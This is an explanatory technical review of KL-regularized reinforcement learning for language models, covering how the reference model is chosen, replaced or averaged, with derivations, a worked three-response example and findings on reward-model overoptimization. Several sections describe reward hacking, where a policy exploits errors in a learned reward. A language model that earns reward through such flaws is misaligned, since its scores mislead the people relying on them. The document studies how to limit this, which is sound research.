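# Choosing and Updating the Reference Model in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

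## What the reference model does, and what changes when it moves

In reinforcement learning, one of the last stages in building a language model, the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring rule gives each response a numerical reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more probable. Because this process does nothing to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour, many training recipes subtract a penalty that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of another language model, called the reference. The reference may be the model as it was before reinforcement learning began, a more recent copy from the same run, or a running average of the run's weights.

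Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, say the penalty keeps training stable, reduces reward hacking (earning a high score through flaws in the reward rather than through better responses), and preserves abilities the model already had. These aims can require different references. A recent reference is enough to keep each update small, but preserving an old ability requires a reference that still has it, which usually means an early one.

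### The objective

Call the model in training the policy, written π. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. The reward r(x, y) may come from a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, or from a program that checks whether an answer is right. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

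The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms it is measured in nats. Because it is weighted by the policy's own probabilities, it penalizes making a rare response common heavily, but barely penalizes dropping one. For example, suppose the reference gives some response a probability of 0.01. The divergence is about 4.6 nats if the policy always writes that response, but only 0.01 nats if the policy never writes it and scales up everything else proportionally.

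Training then maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β, the penalty strength, is an exchange rate: each nat of divergence costs β units of reward. (Notation varies. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), β is the inverse quantity, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty.)

### Starting model, reference and sampling policy

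Training involves three models besides the current policy, and they are easy to confuse because they are usually identical at the first update. The starting model provides the policy's initial weights. The reference model is the one the KL penalty compares the policy against. The sampling policy is the slightly older copy of the policy that generated the responses in the current training batch.

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the supervised model is both the reference and the starting point for the run. The supervised model is a base model (one trained only to predict text) that has had further training on example responses. Using the same model for both roles is probably why so many descriptions don't distinguish the reference from the starting point.

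The sampling policy matters most in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for this kind of training. PPO can take several gradient steps on one batch, so the policy moves away from the copy that generated the batch. For each token, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampling policy. Once that ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction the update favours, clipping removes the incentive to push it further. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant of PPO that replaces clipping with a second KL penalty. This penalty keeps the policy near the previous iterate, while the first keeps it near the reference, and the strength of each is set separately.

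Clipping limits how far the policy moves in a single update, but not how far it drifts over many updates, because each new batch is sampled from a newer policy and the clipping range is recentered on that policy. Only the reference penalty can keep the policy near a fixed point throughout a run, and only if the reference model doesn't change.

The sampling policy can also change while the reference stays fixed. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) analyses online training in which each round collects preferences on responses from the latest policy, refits the reward, and then computes the new policy relative to the original reference.

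Drift here means the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, while the penalty measures its KL divergence from the current reference. The two are equal in the usual setup, where the reference stays fixed at the starting model, but they differ once the reference changes.

### The optimum for a fixed reference

The objective has an exact solution, and the effect of moving the reference follows from it in a few lines. For a single prompt, write the objective as one sum:

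J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression in the inner denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not sum to one. Let Z be their total, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

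The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the identity this way. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity, crediting Korbak and colleagues, and notes that it requires Z to be finite.

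The optimal policy is the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Researchers call this an exponential tilt. A large β, meaning a strong penalty, keeps the policy close to the reference. As β falls toward zero, probability concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference could produce.

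The tilt multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so it can only reweight responses to which the reference already gives nonzero probability. Kang shows that if rewards lie between −B and B, the tilt can change a response's probability by at most a factor of exp(2B/β) in either direction.

Tang and colleagues also note that, at the optimum, r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) takes the same value for every response to a given prompt, which helps in checking calculations. If one response has a higher reward than another, its penalty, β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)), is higher by the same amount.

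### Replacing the reference outright

Hard replacement copies the current policy into the reference at intervals and carries on training. Take the ideal case, in which each round reaches its exact optimum and the reward function never changes. Starting from π_0, the rounds give

π_1 ∝ π_0 exp(r/β)

π_2 ∝ π_1 exp(r/β) ∝ π_0 exp(2r/β)

and, after n rounds,

π_n ∝ π_0 exp(n r/β)

The normalizing constants drop out because they do not depend on the response. The last line is therefore the optimum for a fixed reference π_0 at penalty strength β/n. Ten rounds at β = 1 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1 with the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation for language models. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026)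 makes the related observation that repeated updates of the reference can accumulate tilt in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

In the ideal case, replacing the reference model cannot earn more reward for the same drift from π_0. A policy that earned more reward than π_n at the same drift would score higher on the objective with strength β/n, which is impossible because π_n is the optimum of that objective. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that the tilted policy is the unique best one at each KL budget. It also shows that any policy within the budget that comes close to the same reward must be close to the tilted policy in KL divergence.

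Replacement therefore moves the policy through solutions that it could also have reached with a fixed reference and a smaller β. When the reference is fixed, β determines the policy that a sufficiently long run converges to. With hard replacement, the number of rounds determines where the policy ends up, and if replacement continues indefinitely, the policy approaches the β = 0 solution.

### Four rounds with three responses

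In a small example, β = 1 and a prompt has three possible responses. Response A has starting probability 0.90 and reward 0, B has 0.09 and reward 1, and C has 0.01 and reward 2. C exploits an error in the reward and its true value is 0, the same as A's, so B is the only good answer.

In round one the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074, which total 1.219. Dividing by that total gives 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. Reward minus log-ratio is 0.198, which is log Z, for all three responses, so the check from Tang and colleagues holds. Each later round applies the same factors to the previous round's result.

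| Round | A | B | C | Reward | True reward | KL from current reference | Drift | Same policy with fixed reference at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.09 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | β = 1 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.92 | β = 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 1.46 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 2.49 | β = 1/3 |
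| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 3.67 | β = 1/4 |

Under hard replacement, the true reward peaks at round two and then falls as the policy keeps moving, while the reward being optimized continues to rise. With a fixed reference and β around 0.44, the policy would have stopped almost exactly at the peak.

In round four the policy is only about 0.15 nats from its reference, less than in round two, so someone watching only that number would think the run was settling down. But drift has reached about 3.67 nats, far more than the sum of the per-round distances, which is roughly 0.86. The totals differ because each round's KL weights changes in log probability by that round's policy, while drift weights the whole change by the current policy. By round four the reference already gives C a probability of 0.60, so raising it to 0.84 is a modest step. Relative to the starting model,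 though, C has become 84 times more likely, and this increase dominates the drift because the policy now produces C most of the time. If the rounds continue, the distance from the current reference shrinks toward zero while drift approaches log 100, or about 4.6 nats, as C becomes the only response left.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a formula that explains why C's gains grow in the early rounds. The tilt changes how often a behaviour occurs by the covariance between that behaviour and exp(r/β), measured under the reference and divided by Z. At the start, C is so rare that the covariance is small, and C gains only 0.05. After the reference moves, the covariance is measured under a model that already writes C more often, so C gains 0.20 in round two and 0.34 in round three. The gains shrink only when C has little probability left to gain.

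A fixed reference does not protect against every bad reward either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that KL regularization does not mitigate reward errors with heavy tails, meaning errors that are occasionally enormous. If the reference produces a response once in a billion times, raising its probability to 1 percent adds about 0.15 nats of KL divergence. If the reward model mistakenly scores that response at 10,000, the expected reward rises by about 100, and the KL penalty would not prevent the change at any ordinary β.

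The reference can also follow the policy while remaining partly tied to the starting model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) penalizes divergence from both the initial model π_0 and the current sampling policy π_t, with weights α and 1 − α. The paper proves that the two penalties equal a single penalty for diverging from a reference proportional to π_0^α π_t^(1−α), which interpolates between the two in log-probability.

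Under the ideal assumptions, if the policy after one round is π_0 tilted by c·r/β, the policy after the next is π_0 tilted by ((1 − α)c + 1)·r/β. Over repeated rounds, c converges to 1/α, which gives the optimum for a fixed reference at strength αβ. With β = 1 and α = 1/4, the three-response example converges to the round-four row of the table. Full replacement is the case α = 0, where c grows without limit.

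### Where a real gain could come from

In the ideal case, one could lower β instead of replacing the reference. Any advantage that replacement shows in practice must therefore come from something the derivation leaves out: training that stops short of each round's optimum, weight averaging, or the way a neural network generalizes from sampled responses to unsampled ones.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this directly by training Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. The runs optimized a small reward model trained on labels from a larger "gold" reward model, which served as the ground truth. One run kept its reference and used β = 0.06. The other used β = 0.3 and replaced its reference every 200 steps. By the formula, the two should roughly coincide at step 1,200, after five replacements, because six completed rounds at β = 0.3 correspond to β = 0.05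 with a fixed reference. They did roughly coincide on the reward they were optimizing, but the run with replacement scored significantly higher on the gold reward.

Two identical policies would also have identical gold rewards, so the runs had reached similar scores with different responses. Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i in round i, which in theory has the same optimum as replacing the reference every round. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than replacement.

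In their explanation, once the reward levels off in each round, the gradient shrinks, the policy settles into a flatter region of weight space, and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's outputs. The next round starts in that region, and the new reference keeps the policy close to it. Lowering β while keeping the old reference does not have this effect. The explanation fits their measurements, but their theory assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, which language models do not have.

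The gain from replacement varied by model and dataset. On the summarization task, replacement raised the 1B Pythia model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, but barely changed Qwen 2.5 1.5B's (82.5 against 82.0). On a general instruction-following dataset, with GPT-4.1 Nano as judge, it helped slightly at 0.5B parameters and did slightly worse than an ordinary KL penalty at 1.5B and 3B. Replacement can help for reasons outside the ideal case, but these results don't suggest that it always does.

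Other evidence confirms that ordinary training falls short of the ideal curve, which leaves room for such gains. In theory, β only selects a point on the curve, but when Tang and colleagues varied β while training the 8B Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, the curve itself shifted. Stronger penalties gave more performance per nat but slower progress per update, and training with no penalty was by far the least efficient. Yang and colleagues note that best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference and keeps the highest scorer, often achieves higher reward than elaborate reinforcement learning methods at the same KL. When it does, those methods cannot have found the optimum.

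He and colleagues report a similar gain. On a dialogue-helpfulness task, adding their two-sided penalty to PPO with clipping raised the win rate over the initial model from 80.9 to 90.4 percent and improved the reward at a given KL. They argue that standard PPO confines the policy to the overlap between a region around π_0 and a region around π_t, and that this overlap narrows as training proceeds. However, the exact solution under their method is still only a tilt of π_0, so the improvement must come from how the optimizer gets there.

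Sometimes the implemented penalty differs from the one in the objective. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) examines a popular estimator of the KL divergence, log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1. Its average value is correct, but differentiating it as a loss gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The optimum then becomes β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is not an exponential tilt, and repeated rounds of it do not in general reduce to one round with a smaller β. The β/n rule is therefore only a guide for runs that use this kind of loss, which appears in the pseudocode for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

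### Averaged references and their memory

Instead of jumping at intervals, the reference can follow the policy continuously. An averaged reference has weights θ_ref that are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights θ:

θ_ref ← (1 − μ) θ_ref + μ θ

The averaging rate μ is the share of the current policy mixed into the reference at each update. Zhang and Ba write the same rule with a decay η, where μ = 1 − η, so a decay of 0.99 is an averaging rate of 0.01. The reference stays fixed when μ = 0 and becomes a copy of the current policy at every update when μ = 1.

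A policy from k updates ago contributes a share μ(1 − μ)^k to the average, so the typical age of what the reference contains, called its memory, is about 1/μ updates. With μ = 0.01, the memory is roughly 100 updates. The starting weights still make up 37 percent of the average after 100 updates, but less than 1 percent after 500. If the policy moves steadily in one direction, the reference follows behind it, and the gap stays at about 1/μ updates' worth of movement.

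Whether a given μ is slow or fast therefore depends on the length of the run. With a memory of 1,000 updates, the reference stays nearly fixed over a run of 200 updates, but in a run of 20,000 it retains almost none of the initial model well before the end.

An averaged reference can be roughly compared with hard replacement under two assumptions, neither quite true: every update solves its objective exactly, and averaging weights amounts to averaging log-probabilities, which is plausible only while the two sets of weights are close. Each update then adds μ·r/β to the reference's tilt, so 1/μ updates add as much as one hard replacement. The tilt accumulates smoothly and, as with hard replacement, without limit. Real updates fall far short of solving the objective, so the tilt should accumulate more slowly in practice. Averaging also smooths out noise in the weights, which the tilt formula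 omits. Because the policy and reference now affect each other, some settings can make the gap between them oscillate or grow. Zhang and Ba derive the condition for this.

### Sequence-level and token-level KL

A language model assigns a probability to each token in a response given the tokens before it. The KL divergence over whole responses equals the sum of the KL divergences at each token, averaged over responses written by the policy. Brown and colleagues use this to show that the whole-response and token-by-token views of the penalty agree when future rewards are not discounted. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) notes that the equality requires the policy itself to have written the preceding tokens, a condition readers tend to miss. Summing the token divergences over text sampled from an older policy gives a different quantity.

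Two KL penalties can have the same value but give different training signals. Let ρ_n be the log-ratio between policy and reference at token n. The sequence-level penalty multiplies the gradient for token n by the sum of ρ_n and all later log-ratios in the response, so it also penalizes the token for later divergence. The token-level penalty multiplies the gradient by ρ_n alone.

Suppose a response has two tokens, the first of which is "left" or "right", and the policy and the reference model both give each option a probability of one half. Their distributions for the second token are identical after "left" and have a KL divergence of 2 nats after "right". The expected total divergence is 1 nat, whether it is summed over tokens or computed on whole sequences. A token-level penalty doesn't affect the first token, because the models agree there, and changes only what follows "right". A sequence-level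 penalty also makes "right" less likely, because the models diverge after it.

Tang and Munos call the token-level gradient partial at best, and find that accounting for later tokens improves control of the KL divergence. Zhang and Ba accept that the sequence-level form is the faithful gradient of the stated objective, but still recommend the token-level form for reasoning and agentic tasks, where responses are long and rewards reliable. These positions are compatible because Tang and Munos address how to enforce the penalty as written, while Zhang and Ba address which penalty produces better models. However, the derivation of the optimum, and therefore the β/n rule, assumes the sequence-level objective, so training with a token-level gradient is not guaranteed to reach the same optimum.

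KL figures and values of β are hard to interpret without knowing whether the software sums the divergence over tokens or averages it. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response, far more than any divergence in the three-response example.

### Reward per unit of drift, retained abilities and stability

The reward–drift frontier is the highest reward that a method reaches at each level of drift. To draw it, researchers train at several penalty strengths or record many checkpoints, then plot reward against KL divergence from the starting model. One method beats another if its curve is higher at the same drift. When the responses come from a large fixed pool, the ideal curve can be computed without training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reweights 8,192 sampled responses per prompt by the exponential of their reward and computes the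 resulting gold reward and KL exactly on the pool.

Such a plot is informative only if its horizontal axis is drift. If the axis were distance from the current reference, round four of the example would appear to reach a reward of 1.81 at 0.15 nats, and every method that moves its reference would look more efficient than it is. The vertical axis should, if possible, be a reward that the run did not optimize. The proof that nothing beats the tilt concerns the optimized reward, and Ackermann and colleagues found their difference on the gold reward.

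Measuring retained abilities requires testing the trained model on tasks that the reinforcement learning did not cover. Drift is an imperfect substitute because it is usually computed on training prompts, so it can miss changes elsewhere. Because the KL divergence is asymmetric, drift can also be small even when the policy has lost a good response. In the three-response example, a policy that always answered A would have drifted only 0.11 nats but would never produce B, the one good answer.

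Stability concerns whether reward keeps improving or stalls as training continues, and whether the policy collapses into repetitive or broken output. A fixed reference can stall a long run because the penalty grows as the policy moves away from it, until the penalty cancels the remaining gain in reward. Moving the reference removes this limit. In the three-response example, a fixed reference with β = 1 would have held C at 6 percent.

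## 2015 to 2022: The previous policy or the starting model as the reference

The two obvious references, a recent copy of the policy and the model it started from, come from separate lines of research. Researchers working on robot control and games measured KL divergence from the previous policy to limit the size of each update. Researchers training music and text generators adopted the same penalty but measured it from a fixed copy of the pretrained model, to keep what that model had learned. Because these aims differ, an argument for one kind of reference often doesn't apply to the other.

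### Control tasks: limiting the size of a step

In a control task, an agent observes a state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state, many times over. When the policy changes, so do the states it visits, and data collected under the old policy becomes a worse guide. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), worked out how much worse. They start from a surrogate L(π), which estimates a new policy's total reward using only the states that the old policy visited. At the old policy, the surrogate has the right value and the right gradient, so a small enough step that improves it also improves the true reward. But this gives no indication of how small the step has to be. Their bound supplies the missing limit:

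η(π) ≥ L(π) − C · max_s KL(π_old ‖ π), with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

Here η is the true expected reward, γ is the discount factor for later rewards, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it is than the policy's average behaviour in a given state.

The two sides of the bound are equal when π is the old policy. Any policy that raises the right-hand side therefore also raises the true reward, so repeating the procedure never makes the policy worse. The proof requires the reference to be updated to the current policy at each step. If the penalty measured distance from the starting policy instead, the two sides would no longer be equal at the current policy, and raising the right-hand side would not guarantee that the next policy is better.

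The penalty is far too strict if applied literally. The surrogate can rise by at most 2ε√KL/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 the penalty outweighs any possible gain once a step's KL divergence exceeds about 0.00003 nats. Schulman and colleagues instead maximized L under the constraint that the KL divergence, averaged over visited states, stay below a chosen limit δ. This limit applies to each update separately, so nothing limits how far the policy can move from its starting point over many updates. That makes sense for an agent learning to walk from random weights, because its starting policy has no useful behavior to preserve.

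*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the same bound for training language models with automatically checked rewards. It also uses the previous policy as the reference, and notes that the guarantee holds for the KL divergence in either direction.

Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO), made the moving reference explicit. Each iteration has two stages. The first computes an improved action distribution q from the current policy π_i:

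q(a|s) ∝ π_i(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/η)

Q(s, a) is the estimated total reward after taking action a in state s, and η is a temperature here, whereas TRPO uses η for expected reward. The formula is the exponential tilt from the previous section, with the current policy as the reference. The second stage trains the network to imitate q, under a separate KL limit that keeps it from overfitting the sampled actions. The resulting network becomes the next reference, so MPO performs a hard replacement at each iteration, although it also re-estimates Q.

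Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out that the relative scale of rewards and KL divergences is arbitrary, which makes a fixed penalty strength η hard to choose. They instead fix the permitted KL divergence and find the matching η with a short calculation. With nearly identical settings for every task, including a simulated humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom, MPO often solved tasks about ten times faster than the best earlier methods. Its advantage over TRPO and PPO can't be attributed to the choice of reference, because MPO also learns from stored data and they do not.

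### Why a moving reference averages out errors

Besides keeping steps small, a KL penalty toward a moving reference has the benefit of implicitly averaging the agent's successive value estimates. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) showed this for value iteration, in which the agent repeatedly re-estimates the value of each action and updates its policy to match.

The reason is visible in the replacement derivation once the reward is allowed to change between rounds. Let q_k be the value estimate at update k and λ the penalty strength, and start from a uniform policy. Then

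π_(k+1) ∝ π_k exp(q_k/λ) ∝ exp[(q_0 + q_1 + … + q_k)/λ]

The new policy depends on the sum of all the estimates so far, or equivalently on their mean with a penalty strength of λ/(k + 1). Without the penalty, the agent would choose its action using only the latest estimate, q_k, so any error in q_k would carry over in full. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 100 estimates has an error of about 0.1.

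Vieillard and colleagues turn this into a performance guarantee in which estimation errors average out instead of accumulating. The guarantee worsens linearly with the horizon, the number of steps over which rewards matter, rather than quadratically, as had been usual. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is about 100 steps, so it contributes a factor of about 100 instead of 10,000.

Averaging only helps with errors that vary from one estimate to the next, though. In a simulator, the reward is usually given and the uncertainty lies in predicting future rewards, so averaging deals with much of the problem. But when the reward is itself a network trained on human judgments, it can overrate some kind of response in the same way at every update. Averaging doesn't remove that error, and each update moves the policy further toward those responses. The control argument therefore seems to apply to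 language models where it concerns noise, but not where it relies on trusting the reward.

### Sequence models: keeping what pretraining taught

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) set out the case for a fixed reference before large language models existed. Earlier translation and dialogue systems had begun reinforcement learning from a pretrained network, but training then overwrote what the network had learned. That was acceptable if the reward captured everything that mattered, but the rewards in *Sequence Tutor*, such as a list of rules from a textbook on melody, plainly did not.

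They trained a small recurrent network to predict the next note in melodies taken from 30,000 songs. They then used a frozen copy of the network as the reference and maximized the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the frozen copy. Multiplying by c gives the objective in the previous section, with c as the penalty strength. They contrast their method with Ψ-learning, an earlier algorithm that uses the policy from the previous iteration as the reference.

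Their target network, which supplies the value estimates that the main network learns to match, was a moving average of the main network's weights, with an averaging rate of 0.01. An averaged reference uses the same update rule, but here the averaging only stabilized the value estimates, and the reference stayed frozen.

Training corrected most of the faults that the rules targeted. The original network placed 63.3 percent of its notes in excessively repeated runs, and all three versions of the method brought this to nearly zero. A comparison run started from the same weights but used the musical rules alone, with no reference. At the end of training, the frozen network gave that run's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026 each, which is the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible notes and rests. By this measure, starting from pretrained weights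 had preserved nothing, while the versions with a reference stayed measurably closer to the frozen network over three million training steps.

Listeners also preferred the melodies from all three versions to those from the original network. The listening test left out the run without a reference, so it shows that the rules improved the music but not whether the penalty helped.

In a second experiment, the model generated drug-like molecules as strings of characters. It could score well by repeatedly writing a single nitrogen atom or by writing a long chain of carbon atoms, so Jaques and colleagues had to add penalties to the reward to prevent this. Even then, the model tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3 to 35.8 percent, but a standard score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. They partly attributed this to carbon already being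 very likely under the pretrained network, which meant that using it as the reference did little to discourage carbon-heavy molecules.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) later gave the fixed reference a theoretical interpretation in which the starting model is the prior, the reward acts as evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. MPO has a similar derivation but uses the current policy as the prior. Under this interpretation, hard replacement with an unchanged reward makes the posterior the new prior, and training then applies the same evidence again as if it were new.

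### GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Three papers from OpenAI made a fixed reference model standard practice for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 models on rewards learned from human comparisons. Their reference was the model they started reinforcement learning from, which for story continuation was a language model further trained on books. They wanted the KL penalty to keep outputs varied and within the range where the reward model was reliable. In the story task, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because people judged only its style.

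They also let β vary. After each batch, a controller compares the measured KL divergence with a target and raises β if the divergence is too high or lowers it if it is too low, by at most 2 percent at a time. Like TRPO and MPO, this method sets a distance and adjusts the penalty strength to match. But TRPO limits how far the policy moves in each step, whereas a KL target with a fixed reference limits its drift over the whole run. In the ideal case, choosing a target is equivalent to choosing β, because either choice determines a point on the reward–drift frontier.

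In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a supervised model, trained on human-written summaries, as the reference. They added the KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model was trained on.

InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, also used its supervised model as the reference, mainly to limit over-optimization of the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the policy still did worse after reinforcement learning on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Raising β reduced the reward substantially and never fully restored those two scores. Using GPT-3 as the reference instead gave similar results.

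Adding a pretraining loss, which raises the probability of ordinary text from the original training data during reinforcement learning, worked better. The likely reason is that this loss acts directly on a broad sample of text, while a KL penalty acts only on responses to the prompts used in the run and leaves the policy free to change elsewhere. So even the paper that did most to establish the fixed reference didn't rely on it alone to protect earlier abilities.

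### How much drift a reward model can support

None of this work had carefully measured how true quality changes with drift, because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, whose scores they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back 10 percent for validation, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

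They write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, a supervised GPT-3 model. For best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning, the gold reward follows

R_bon(d) = d(α − βd)

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d)

with separate values of α and β for each method. (This β is a fitted constant, not the penalty strength.) Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e² times the KL divergence of the peak, or about 7.4 times. The second formula can't hold very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

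Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold reward well. For reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every size of proxy reward model, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold reward peaked at a higher KL divergence with larger proxies. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

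Best-of-n sampling searches near the initial policy, and its KL divergence from that policy grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and some of that drift was unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two different algorithms have optimized. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. A plot of reward against drift still fairly shows what a method gains for the drift it uses, but readers also need the plot of gold against proxy reward to tell whether a method resists reward hacking or has simply optimized less.

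#### What a stronger penalty changed

Nearly all the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the formula describes drift unrestrained by a reference. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in a separate set of runs, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, stronger penalties gave more proxy reward, as the theory of the tilt predicts, but not measurably more gold reward. All the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against drift, and a stronger penalty only made the policy stop earlier on that curve, much as ending the run early would have.

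So the extra proxy reward was not real improvement, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider with the penalty than without it. If this holds generally, a fixed reference helps control where training settles but doesn't improve the policies it passes through on the way. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and it comes from a single pairing of policy and reward model.

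Gao and colleagues' runs also had an implicit moving reference, because PPO's clipping holds the policy near a recent copy of itself. As a side effect, this slows drift from the initial model. Clipping seemed to produce less over-optimization than the explicit penalty did, and they say they don't know why. They did not set up a controlled comparison, so this is weak evidence at most, but it is consistent with the later finding by Ackermann and colleagues that replacing the reference gave more gold reward at a similar proxy reward.

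#### Repeated rounds with a new reward model

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate what happens if developers collect fresh preference data and train a new reward model at intervals. Suppose each of k rounds covers a distance d/k, distances add up, and α and β stay the same. The total is then

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is higher than a single round by βd log k. At the distance where one round would peak, the single-round reward is βd, so four rounds would multiply it by about 2.4. The assumptions are strong, and the formula must break down when rounds become very short.

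The benefit here comes from the new reward models, each trained on responses from the latest policy. This calculation gives no reason to expect a gain from copying the policy into the reference while keeping the old reward model. Training reported as "iterated" often changes both the reward model and the reference at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

#### Later tests of the curves

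*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward, the formula had half the fitting error of a quadratic curve.

In 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* took up a question that Gao and colleagues had left without a clean answer, namely how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. In its theoretical model, with M comparisons and a drift budget of K nats, the best achievable gain grows as

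√min(log M, K)

More drift helps up to the minimum. Beyond that point, there is too little data to distinguish good responses from lucky ones, and further drift risks over-optimization. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward closely followed the predicted √log M, and the same form also fit well when simulated disagreement flipped a third of the labels. These results support a limit on useful drift. However, the policies came from best-of-n sampling and an exponential tilt computed on a fixed pool of responses, so the experiments didn't retest whether a stronger penalty changes the gold frontier in actual reinforcement learning.

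### When small drift can still be harmful

A limit on drift protects the policy only if harmful changes require a lot of drift. In the previous section's example, one wildly overrated response let the policy get a large expected reward with little drift. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that this is possible whenever the reward has a heavy tail under the reference, meaning that the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

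The proof constructs a policy that raises the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the expected reward. Suppose the tail probability is t⁻³ and c = 10. For t = 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.15 nats, as in that example. For t = 1,000,000, rewards above t are much rarer, but the policy raises their probability to only 0.001 percent, and the KL divergence drops to about 0.0003 nats. As t grows, the KL divergence approaches zero while the gain in expected reward stays near 10 or above. With an exponential tail, e⁻ᵗ, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats however large t is.

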